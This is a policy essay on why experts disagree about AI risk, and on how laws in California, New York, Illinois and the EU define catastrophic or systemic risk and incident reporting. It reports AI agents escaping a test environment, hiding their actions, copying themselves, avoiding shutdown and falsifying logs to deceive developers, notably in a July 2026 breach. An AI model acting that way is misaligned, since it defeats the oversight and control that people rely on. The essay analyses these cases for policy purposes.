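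The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face doesn't fully fit either side's view. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the risks come mainly from deploying AI, and that an unreliable system would fail in minor jobs before anyone trusted it with important ones. But OpenAI's agents did their damage before anyone had trusted them with a job. On the other hand, people regained control and the losses were small, as one would expect if AI remains a technology that people can contain. The breach can't show whether people could also contain a much more capable system.

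### Nonproliferation or resilience?

The alternative to resilience is nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain a dangerous capability. Governments can control exports of advanced chips, require licences to build powerful models, or ban open-weight ones. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues for a version aimed at terrorists and other rogue actors. It compares AI chips to uranium, whose scarcity made it possible to restrict nuclear weapons. Governments would track the chips and guard against smuggling, while developers would protect their models' weights and screen for malicious users.

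Some argue that attackers have the advantage in the areas that matter most. A new germ can spread around the world before anyone has a vaccine, and many viruses still have no cure. Power stations and waterworks often run software with known flaws because the system can't be shut down for an update or the supplier has gone out of business. Defenders have to fix every one of these flaws because an attacker needs to find only one.

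Narayanan and Kapoor point out that free hacking tools have for years found software flaws on a scale no human could match, and that these tools ended up helping defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. But in a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they admit that defences took time to catch up with the internet, and that for a while 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites. They also say that AI now puts schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

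The two sides disagree less about the facts than their slogans suggest. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, can be fairly secure. Whether wide access to AI helps defenders therefore depends on the target. A legislature could reasonably restrict AI help with pathogens while encouraging banks to use AI to search their own code for flaws.

The disagreement is sharper over whether restrictions can last. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has nothing like uranium for governments to restrict, because the main techniques are public and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate that open-weight models are four to seven months behind in hacking supports them, at least for that skill. Governments can restrict chips, which are scarce, but that doesn't stop people from downloading a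 finished open-weight model.

Even a few months' delay can be useful, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that voluntary checks before a release could give defenders time to prepare. In the short run, nonproliferation and resilience therefore work together, since the delay is worth little unless somebody uses it to fix hospital computers. They worry more about what a government would do next to make the delay longer. They call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on harms nobody has demonstrated, restricts people who did not cause them, and bypasses the normal process of lawmaking. They say anyone proposing such measures should state where the restrictions would end, such as whether they would cover publishing research or researchers moving abroad.

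Kapoor and Narayanan cite encryption as a precedent. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, tried to require secret access for itself, and began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. It later withdrew these restrictions, and online banking and shopping came to depend on encryption. The case shows that governments sometimes restrict the wrong thing, but not how often, and Kapoor and Narayanan themselves describe nuclear nonproliferation as enormously costly but at least somewhat enforceable.

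Proponents of resilience acknowledge that governments don't invest in it. It needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few companies by executive order. A legislator should therefore compare the resilience and the nonproliferation she can expect to get. Export controls may be worse than well-funded hospital security but better than a hospital security plan that nobody pays for.

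### Open-weight models and concentrated power

For some decisions, there may be no rule that avoids doing damage if Ruth, Omar or Ingrid is wrong about the danger.

Releasing a model's weights counters concentrated power because small companies and universities can use and study the model without a large developer's permission. It also removes the safeguards against misuse and makes it impossible to switch off every copy. Keeping the weights secret preserves those controls but lets the developer decide who can use and study the model.

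The immediate conflict over open models is smaller than it sounds. The AI Futures Project says that hardly anyone in AI safety wants to ban open models while leaving corporate ones alone, and it expects the large companies to reach dangerous capabilities first. Hendrycks and colleagues would allow unrestricted release of dual-use technology that mainly helps defenders, but not of technology that attackers could use to cause a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor also want to judge each field by its balance between attack and defence.

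All of them therefore need measurements of how much a particular model would help an attacker. According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), a paper about the AI research conference's role in policy, even experts who disagree about the risk of open models agree that it should be assessed as marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond that of existing tools.

Nobody can undo the release of a model, so it is worth doing more to gather information before a release than before a decision that the legislature can reverse. However, people who would have used the model also lose something while they wait.

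Supervision can also concentrate power. A licence that costs every developer $10 million is a minor expense for a large company but would put a start-up out of business. The remaining companies then have fewer competitors, and if thousands of hospitals and banks rely on one model, a flaw in it affects them all. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread widely because so many people used Microsoft Windows.

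The AI Futures Project answers that most serious proposals bind large corporations, and so would limit their power as well as the danger from their models. It also asks whether a government could impose sanctions on terrorists more easily with a few large banks or with thousands of cryptocurrencies. This comparison is a good reason to prefer a few developers if the government has to act quickly, but it doesn't resolve the worry about shared flaws, because a failure at one of the few large banks would do far more damage than the collapse of one small cryptocurrency. A law can avoid some of the conflict by exempting small developers, as long as the most dangerous systems come from large ones.

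At the extreme, a government could put all advanced AI development into a single national project. This would leave only one developer to supervise, but whoever ran it might gain overwhelming power. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance could sustain a totalitarian regime that nobody could overthrow, but they reject the single project mainly because of how rival states would react.

### Competition with China

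The worked example assumed that the danger stays the same whatever the legislature does. This is often false for structural risk, because a rule also changes what other people do. An American law that slows training at home might reduce the chance of losing control of an American system. But if China used the time to overtake the United States, American leaders might later take greater risks to catch up. If the United States sped up instead, it could frighten China into speeding up too.

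Hendrycks and colleagues describe how fear of losing makes leaders accept dangers they would otherwise refuse. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. They suggest that a government that believed its rival was about to gain permanent dominance might accept a risk of 10 per cent or more of losing control of its AI. A rule that leaves this fear in place may achieve little, even if it is well designed for a single country. In a model of the race by RAND, an American research organisation, countries have reason to keep speeding up until they can coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks, which means that each side knows about the dangers and knows that the other side knows.

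Their own remedy is deterrence, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction. Each state would threaten to sabotage any rival project that seemed close to dominance, using cyberattacks or, as a last resort, strikes on data centres. This might discourage a reckless race, but a mistaken attack could start a war. The plan therefore includes clear warnings about what would trigger each response, and data centres built far from cities. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, which discusses the proposal, notes that great powers afraid of falling under a rival's control have sometimes started preventive wars.

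Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried about a race to deploy unsafe AI, because accidents mostly hurt the country that allows them. They note that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations. But their analysis leaves out military AI, which the AI Futures Project considers central to any arms race. The American armed forces buy AI from the same companies that sell it to the public, so a rule for civilian models also affects military strength. Exempting the armed forces could leave out some of the systems most likely to cause trouble.

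In exercises that RAND ran, participants' beliefs about the danger changed the policies they chose. They advised the US government on how to respond to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that the advice depended on how much time participants thought they had, which in turn depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted more aggressive action, which would have meant cutting short the government's normal procedures. Although the exercises did not involve real legislative decisions, participants drew different conclusions from the same scenario.

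Some strategists look for a policy that doesn't depend on who is right about the race. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the United States better able to survive whatever happens, by protecting its AI industry and preparing for an enemy's AI weapons, rather than trying to win the race or slow it down. Even this could worry China, which may find it hard to distinguish preparations to counter AI weapons from preparations to use them.

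### Agreeing on the rule and leaving out the reasons

People who will never agree about the danger may still agree on a rule. Lawyers call this an incompletely theorized agreement. It suits cases where the practical problem is urgent and the underlying argument won't end soon. In 1948 the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, although its members had different religions and ideologies and disagreed about where the rights came from. A law against AI-generated disinformation could win support in the same way. One group might support it to protect next year's election, and another to help the public think clearly about more powerful AI later.

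Arnold and Toner (2024) proposed such a programme in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, while two groups of campaigners were attacking each other. The "doomers" feared a future catastrophe, and the "ethicists" cared about present harms such as surveillance and poor working conditions. Arnold and Toner thought the quarrel was helping technology companies defeat both groups. They listed measures that each group could support for its own reasons: more expertise in government, better ways to measure AI, independent audits, a public system for tracking incidents, disclosure by developers, and clear liability for damage.

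A year later, people with much clearer disagreements did something similar. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* is an essay by Narayanan, Kapoor, three of the "AI 2027" authors and Nicholas Carlini. It grew out of a July 2025 workshop whose participants looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. The essay defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can, as well as the best of them but faster and more cheaply. Its authors agree that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI arrives, and would not be one if strong AGI arrived within a decade.

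Narayanan and Kapoor also agree with AI 2027 on several policies. Today's AI systems should not have independent control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres. Frontier developers should have to disclose their safety measures and let independent auditors evaluate models during and after training. The law should protect whistleblowers and outside researchers, and governments should hire people who understand the technology. Governments should also watch for any company whose AI is rapidly improving itself in secret. AI 2027 predicts that such self-improvement will lead to superintelligence, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to run into practical obstacles, but both sides think secrecy would be dangerous.

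The essay is strong evidence that people can agree on rules without agreeing on a forecast. The AI Futures Project has described its opponents as "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents". But the essay's six writers already favour some regulation, so it provides little evidence about whether they could persuade someone who wants none.

Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, look for agreement on goals. They name two conditions for benefiting from AI: people must keep meaningful control over their lives while living alongside it, and rival powers must remain stable enough to make that possible. Yuan (2026), who introduced a Chinese version of the report, highlights its claim that neither Washington nor Beijing wants to lose the power to decide its own future. Agreement on goals is easier to reach but does less to guide policy. Two governments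 could agree that each should keep the power to decide its own future, and each could conclude that it must win the race to do so.

### What these agreements leave out

Most of the shared rules produce information, but few specify what to do with it. Suppose an auditor finds that a new model tried to copy itself to an outside computer in three of 1,000 tests. Someone who expects superintelligence might want the developer to stop training. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception by AI systems as an engineering problem, so they might want the developer to fix the fault and retest the model. Both camps agreed on the audit, but the regulator still has to choose between their responses.

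The Asterisk essay leaves out the hardest choices: whether governments should restrict open-weight models, slow down training or limit chip exports to China. In these cases, one camp thinks the other's remedy does harm, as with training oversight (−20 points). Arnold and Toner acknowledged that their list was not a comprehensive agenda.

Broad wording can also hide a disagreement. Everyone who signed the essay opposes giving today's AI control of critical systems, but a note explains that the AI 2027 authors might hand over important decisions later, once the systems were rigorously proven safe. An electricity company could not tell from the essay whether software that balances its grid counts as controlling a critical system. The essay also calls the spread of AI through the economy generally good. People who fear passive loss of control, who had no separate representative among the authors,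 would probably want that sentence changed.

An agreement between people with different forecasts may last only as long as those forecasts support the same policy. The authors expected that, before strong AGI, AI would mostly be a tool and would not work independently for long periods. The Hugging Face breach fits that expectation badly, and the two camps could draw opposite conclusions from it. If so, they will have to renegotiate when they have the least time to do so.

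Agreement between the camps is not enough to get laws passed. Both support transparency, audits and protection for safety research, but Kapoor and Narayanan complain that they have yet to see concrete federal action on these measures. The obstacle is partly the weakness of Congress and probably also opposition from companies and politicians who belong to neither camp, rather than disagreement between the two.

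A legislature could partly solve this by deciding in advance how the law would respond to a finding. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* recommends agreeing beforehand on warning signs and on the response to each. For example, the law might require only incident reports at first, and begin training oversight if independent investigators confirmed that agents from two different developers had escaped their test environments and tried to avoid shutdown. Omar could accept the delay because the stronger rule would follow without another vote, and Ruth could accept the rule because it would apply only after an event she considers unlikely. They would still have to agree on what counts as an escape and who decides that one has happened, and the plan would fail if the first escape were irreversible. Contributors to the joint essay have taken a step in this direction by working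 on measurements that could show early which of their two futures is coming.

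## Why do experts disagree, and have official assessments narrowed the gap?

Legislators could agree on warning signs more easily if experts already agreed on the risks. Experts broadly agree on which dangers are possible, but their estimates of how likely the worst ones are can differ by a factor of more than 100. Since 2023, governments have commissioned scientific reports to find common ground, and two research projects have tried to work out why the experts disagree.

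### Eight weeks with the other side

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises an eight-week experiment in April and May 2023, in which 22 people who disagreed about AI's risks tried to find out why. The institute recruited 11 sceptics, including nine superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting world events). Staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that paid for the project, and others in the effective altruism movement recommended the 11 specialists in the "concerned" group.

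Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Many participants did not credit the project's arguments for their change of mind. Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's case well.

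The two groups' final estimates were still more than 160 times apart. A legislator whose choice of rule depended on whether the risk was above 1 per cent would get opposite answers from them. But the sceptics' figure was about 1 in 800, and many of them considered their own forecasts worryingly high, so even a legislator who trusted only the sceptics might want developers to report serious incidents.

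The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions, usually to be resolved by 2030, whose answers would most change their minds. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Theoretical arguments had not persuaded the sceptics, but they said a real demonstration would. The concerned group would worry less if years of progress passed without one. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face only partly answers the question, because OpenAI's agents escaped and hid their actions, but people stopped them.

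No single answer was likely to bring the groups together. The institute expected the answer to one of its best questions to close the gap by only about 5 per cent. The concerned group's main questions were about research into keeping AI systems in line with human intentions, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. Progress in many AI capabilities was unlikely to settle much of the disagreement, so rising test scores since 2023 may have changed fewer minds than one would expect.

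The groups agreed more about the distant future. Both thought it about 90 per cent likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields. The sceptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next 1,000 years at 30 per cent, and the concerned group put it at 40 per cent. The two groups disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

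The two groups reached these numbers from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived, and it put more trust in arguments with many steps. One reader defended such arguments in a comment on the summary, pointing out that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain it, while a sceptic can cite the record. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people chosen for their accuracy is a bad sign. It is sensible to presume that a long argument is wrong, but doing so would also lead people to dismiss the rare one that was right.

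The institute chose its participants because they disagreed, so the experiment can't show how common either view is among experts. The estimates are also three years old, and some participants may have changed their minds since the breach.

### What podcast guests disagree about

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the causes of disagreement in long podcast interviews. They collected what guests had said about AI's risks and effects in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. Two AI models separately broke each guest's reasoning into premises, and a third checked their work against the source and wrote the final version.

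The models sorted the premises into claims about present facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions, and value judgements. They also filled in unstated premises, which about three-quarters of the conclusions needed. Koçak and colleagues then had the models pair optimistic and pessimistic conclusions on the same topic and look for premises that could not both be true. They called a disagreement a "root" if it would remain after the two speakers had settled all the others.

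The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will develop and whether people could recover from its failures. LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, with good AI systems available to counter bad ones. Yampolskiy thinks that controlling a superintelligence forever would be like keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a century or more, with no second chance after a failure.

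The table gives the results for existential risk, based on 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. Definitions account for the small remainder.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises (%) | Share of root disagreements (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6 | 40.1 |
| Forecasts | 10.7 | 25.7 |
| Present facts | 38.6 | 19.0 |
| Values | 16.6 | 11.1 |

The guests disagreed about present facts much less often than one would expect from how much they discussed them. About two-thirds of the root disagreements were about forecasts or claims about cause and effect. In arguments about jobs, nearly half were about forecasts alone. Values and definitions seemed to matter more in arguments about AI companions, but that sample was too small to be sure.

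These percentages are less useful to a lawmaker than the individual arguments, because they combine misuse with autonomous AI. LeCun's conclusion, for example, covers rogue superintelligence, bioweapons and AI-driven persuasion together. Twelve speakers warned that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that left no place for humans. Some optimists replied that nobody has a credible near-term path to superintelligence, and others that a designed machine would lack the drives to do such harm. On misuse, LeCun predicted that people's own AI assistants would block manipulative messages much as a spam filter does. Disputes about misuse should be easier to settle, because researchers could test such an assistant now but cannot yet test a superintelligence.

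The study has several weaknesses. Fridman's guests often discuss science and technology, and a panel of trade unionists or nurses might have argued more about values. A real conversation between two guests might have cleared up some differences and revealed others. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments, found nothing invented, and had no reservations about 196 of them. But classifying a disagreement takes more judgement than extracting what people said. For example, "AI will improve gradually" is a forecast and "gradual improvement leaves time for repairs" is a claim about cause and effect, but a speaker may treat them as one thought.

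Even so, the podcast study and the 2023 experiment reached similar conclusions by very different methods. People who disagree about existential risk mostly want the same outcome but differ in what they expect AI to do.

### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

The causes of disagreement fall into four groups, and evidence can do more about some than others.

| Cause | A question that divides experts | What could settle it |
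|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of capability | When will AI far surpass people in every field? | Mostly time, with partial answers from tests |
| Views of how systems will behave | How often will AI systems develop dangerous goals? | Experiments and investigations of incidents |
| Expectations about institutions | Will society respond adequately to the danger? | Its response to smaller incidents, in part |
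| Values | How much should people give up to avoid a small chance of disaster? | Negotiation or a vote |

New models will partly settle disputes about capability, but legislators may have to act before those models appear. Trials and simulated attacks can measure what today's models add to a criminal's skills. They provide less evidence about whether killing everyone would remain difficult for a far more advanced system, another question that divided the groups in 2023.

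Experiments, such as the tests METR wants to run on the agents from the Hugging Face breach, can also narrow disputes about AI behaviour. However, people who accept the results may still disagree about whether they apply to stronger systems. The October 2026 review of laboratory studies also found serious flaws in most of the existing evidence.

Expectations about institutions are unusual because legislators' own decisions affect whether they come true. An expert may give a low probability of disaster because they expect governments to respond well. If legislators then treat that estimate as a reason to do nothing, they remove the basis for it. Legislators should therefore ask experts for two estimates, one assuming a strong government response and one assuming none.

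Values played a small part in the podcast arguments about existential risk, where nobody had to defend human extinction. They matter more for legislators, who must decide how many delayed medicines or lost jobs to accept in return for making extinction less likely.

Koçak and colleagues describe a disagreement about jobs that mixes values with predictions. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs. They disagree about whether the gains will be widely shared and whether displaced workers will find new work without help, and economists could study both questions. They also disagree about whether a change that is good on average still calls for urgent action on behalf of the people it harms, which is a question of values that no study can answer.

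Evidence may also arrive too late to persuade people. Koçak and colleagues warn that disputes about forecasts could harden into conflicts over identity as the subject becomes more political. The 2023 experiment gives this worry some support, since one highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds.

### From Bletchley to the safety reports

In November 2023, governments including those of the United States and China signed a declaration at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. It aimed partly to identify the AI safety risks that concerned them all. Bengio and colleagues report that the declaration emphasised dangers from the most advanced AI, including misuse, control problems and cybersecurity, and also recognised wider effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. The governments reached the first of the three levels of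 agreement, that these dangers were possible, but did not rank them or estimate how likely they were.

The summit also led to the *International AI Safety Report*, which was meant to give governments a shared scientific understanding. People with opposed forecasts worked on the 2026 edition. Sayash Kapoor, who helped write it, and Arvind Narayanan, who advised on it, expect AI to remain a normal technology. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who also contributed, are far more worried about losing control of it. They could all contribute partly because the report makes no policy recommendations and doesn't commit any individual to its contents.

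The first edition, in January 2025, described loss of control as a hypothetical future danger. It reported broad agreement that existing systems could not cause it, but opinions on its future likelihood ranged from implausible to likely. The second edition, in February 2026, still described current systems as lacking the necessary capabilities.

The evidence about what could make a loss of control possible had changed more. By 2026, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, compared with under 10 minutes a year earlier. Models also more often recognised when they were being tested. At a meeting in February 2026, Bengio named autonomous agents as a key emerging risk, according to dig.watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026). He was concerned that they could work for long periods, use passwords and the internet, and interact with one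 another while people supervised them less.

The second edition therefore showed more agreement on what to watch for, but hardly any more on how likely a loss of control is. It also concentrated on emerging risks at the frontier and dropped bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a new United Nations panel. The narrower scope probably made the report easier to agree on, but it excluded the argument over whether frontier risks deserve more attention than the ones it dropped.

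### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that the Assembly approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The United States was also not among the 29 countries that nominated advisers for the 2026 safety report. American scientists worked on both projects as individuals, but their government, which oversees many of the leading AI companies, has not endorsed either attempt at a shared assessment.

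In its preliminary report of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems are lacking. It found growing evidence that agents already violate instructions, and no scientific guarantee that they won't. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely could accept these firm statements about present safeguards.

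The panel and the safety report agree on much, but they aren't fully independent of each other. Bengio chairs the safety report and co-chairs the panel, and at least two other panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the report. Both describe an "evidence dilemma". Bengio and colleagues say that acting too early can entrench ineffective rules and waiting can leave society exposed, but the panel's summary mentions only the danger of waiting.

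In September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first paper on a single topic, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which dealt with the Hugging Face breach. The immediate lesson, according to the panel, was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. Its graver concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat the uncertainty as a sign of safety.

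Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the UN panel's reason for separating bad goals from ordinary errors. Improving a system will often help if it makes mistakes because it lacks knowledge or skill, but better planning may make it more dangerous if it is pursuing the wrong goal. Because the two explanations suggest opposite remedies, it matters a great deal whether the panel chose the right one for the breach.

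*The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) argues that the panel's assessment did not narrow the disagreement. It says the panel treated a company's misconduct as a technical mystery and neglected an established remedy, holding the company liable. This criticism is a little unfair, because the panel did identify failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response, and it has no mandate to prescribe policy. But listing those failures does not settle who should pay for them, and a legislator who read only the panel's account might turn to engineers for a remedy before the courts.

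Others disagree about which risks should take priority, rather than how likely they are. When the UN Security Council discussed AI that September, it focused on existential risks. A former OECD official complains in IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* that this left out AI's effects on work and inequality, which are already harming people and can be just as serious.

The panel's paper also added to the confusion over terms. It defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. That definition could include the Hugging Face breach, since the agents got out of the test environment that was meant to constrain them. The more usual definition excludes the breach because it requires that control be impossible or extremely costly to regain. Two legislators could therefore each cite an official source and still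 disagree about whether loss of control has already happened.

In November 2026, three years after the Bletchley summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking for common terminology and comparable assessments at another AI safety summit, in Barbados, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that at the end of the summit he called on countries to begin discussing a shared framework for managing the risks.

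### What a record of disagreement gives a legislator

A report that sets out expert disagreement makes it harder for either side of the debate to mislead a legislator. If a campaigner tells her science has shown that a loss of control is inevitable, she can point out that the UN panel declined to predict one. She can also cite the panel's finding that nobody can guarantee an agent will obey instructions when a company claims that its own agents certainly will.

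Conflicting results can show a legislator where to look for a remedy. The panel's preliminary report cites a roughly 15 per cent relative fall in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, while Danish data show almost no effect. The panel sees this difference as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. If the legislator is worried about young workers, she could start by asking what Denmark does differently, though the panel had not shown that any particular Danish policy was responsible.

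A report written by consensus can leave out information that policymakers need. The UN panel has a mandate to document disagreements as well as agreement, but Maria Ressa, one of its co-chairs, said that it had included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). This protects the panel from accusations of alarmism but hides what a worried minority thinks.

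When a danger is severe, the minority view can matter more than the majority view. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 of 40 experts put the chance of a disaster at 1 in 1,000 and the other ten put it at 1 in 10. A report of only the majority view would give 1 in 1,000. A legislator who weighted every expert equally would get an average of about 1 in 39. She might have good reasons to trust the majority more, but she can only weigh the minority's view if she knows about it.

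The most useful record of expert disagreement would give the range of estimates, each side's reasons, and the findings that would change each side's mind. Bengio and colleagues took a step towards this by adding scenarios and forecasts to the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. Researchers in the 2023 experiment went further by asking both groups which discoveries would matter to them. A legislature could base reporting rules on those questions, for example by requiring developers to disclose any case in which a model copied itself without permission or resisted a shutdown. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could also ask its own members the same questions before it publishes its first comprehensive report in 2027.

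## How have AI laws and bills defined the dangers?

A legislature that makes developers report dangerous incidents has to define them, and any definition reflects what its drafters thought could go wrong. They usually state some of this explicitly, for example by listing weapons, but readers have to infer the rest. If a law covers only models trained with enormous computing power, its drafters must have thought that smaller ones were less urgent to regulate. A definition that counts only deaths and property damage leaves out harms such as a rigged election.

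### One definition in three states

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. According to the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of a database of AI legislation, a "catastrophic risk" has to reach a certain size and arise in a certain way. The size is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a frontier model that does one of three things:

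- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human supervision
- evades the control of its developer or user

The first is misuse and the third is loss of control. The second could be either, but it counts only if nobody is supervising the model. If a gang used a model to attack hospitals and directed it at every step, the attack would apparently fall outside the definition, regardless of how many patients died. This gap is surprising because the law's preamble lists AI-enabled hacking as one of the dangers.

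The law hardly covers ordinary accidents. A medical model could kill hundreds of people by missing fatal drug combinations, without helping to build a weapon, committing one of the listed crimes or evading anyone's control. The law also omits structural risks, because the words "single incident" leave out harm that builds up over years, such as an electricity company gradually becoming unable to operate without an AI system. Risks from the federal government's lawful activities are excluded as well.

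An earlier draft of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 deaths, according to an analysis for the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Both that threshold and the later one are far below the several million deaths in Chin's definition of a catastrophe.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect in January 2027, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed in July 2026, copy California's definition almost word for word. New York's law, like California's, does not count a fall in share prices as property damage, so an event like the 2010 flash crash would not qualify in New York or California.

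In these laws, legislators agreed on which disasters were possible and set out how bad a harm must be, but left developers to judge how likely it is, the aspect of risk on which experts differ most. SB 53 requires the largest developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a framework that explains how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. A later analysis for the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee pointed out that the law does not prescribe standards for this decision.

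### What the EU means by "systemic risk"

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines the dangers much more broadly and sets no minimum number of deaths. It describes a systemic risk as one that comes specifically from the most capable general-purpose models and has a significant effect on the EU market, either because so many people use the models or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It presumes that a model is capable enough to pose such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold.

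A definition this broad could cover almost anything, so much of the practical detail is in the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign the code agree to always assess four dangers. Three resemble California's: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The fourth, harmful manipulation, means using AI to change people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale, and the state laws have no equivalent.

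The code also defines loss of control more broadly, as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, even if the loss isn't permanent. Its entry on cyberattacks doesn't exempt attacks that a human supervises, so it would cover the gang attacking hospitals.

| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Term | Systemic risk | Catastrophic risk |
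| Dangers named | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation | Weapons of mass destruction, unsupervised cyberattacks and certain crimes, evading control |
| Size of harm | No fixed number | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage |
| Models covered | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations |
| Stage covered | The model's whole life, but with an exemption for research before it goes on the market | Development, storage, use and deployment |
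| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois |

### A break-in that hurts nobody

Suppose a developer is testing the hacking skills of an unreleased agent. The agent escapes the test environment, breaks into another firm's servers and copies some files before the developer's staff stop it. The other firm spends $2 million on repairs, and nobody is hurt. The case resembles the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026. Would the developer have to tell a regulator?

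SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", and three of them require harm: tampering with or stealing a model's weights, when this leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true; and a loss of control that causes death or injury. None of these three covers the break-in, because nobody was hurt and $2 million is far below the $1 billion threshold.

The fourth, in section 22757.11(d)(4), does not require any harm. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and it must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

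Whether the developer must report the escape therefore depends on how the agent got out. If the agent used a connection left open by mistake and didn't try to hide, it deceived nobody and the developer has nothing to report. If the agent falsified its logs first, the developer probably has to report the incident within 15 days. The developer would struggle to rely on the exception for evaluations, since the test was about hacking rather than deception. But the developer would still have to decide whether the incident showed a material increase in catastrophic risk, and it has an obvious incentive to decide that it did not.

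So a Californian official might hear about an agent that lied but not about one that did the same damage openly. That is a poor way to sort incidents, because an agent that escapes a test environment without lying can be equally good evidence that the company's test environments aren't secure.

The official could also find out in other ways. Normally every three months, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The break-in might appear in a summary if the developer treated the test as internal use and assessed it. The hacked firm could also file a report as a member of the public, but it would need to know whose agent had attacked it, and the state does not have to read such reports.

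New York and Illinois use the same four categories, so companies must report the same incidents there, within 72 hours. Illinois also requires yearly independent audits from 2028, but in the text its Senate passed, the auditor checks compliance with the section on safety frameworks, and incident reporting is in a different section. An auditor might notice an unreported break-in while examining how the company responds to incidents, but finding one is not the auditor's main job.

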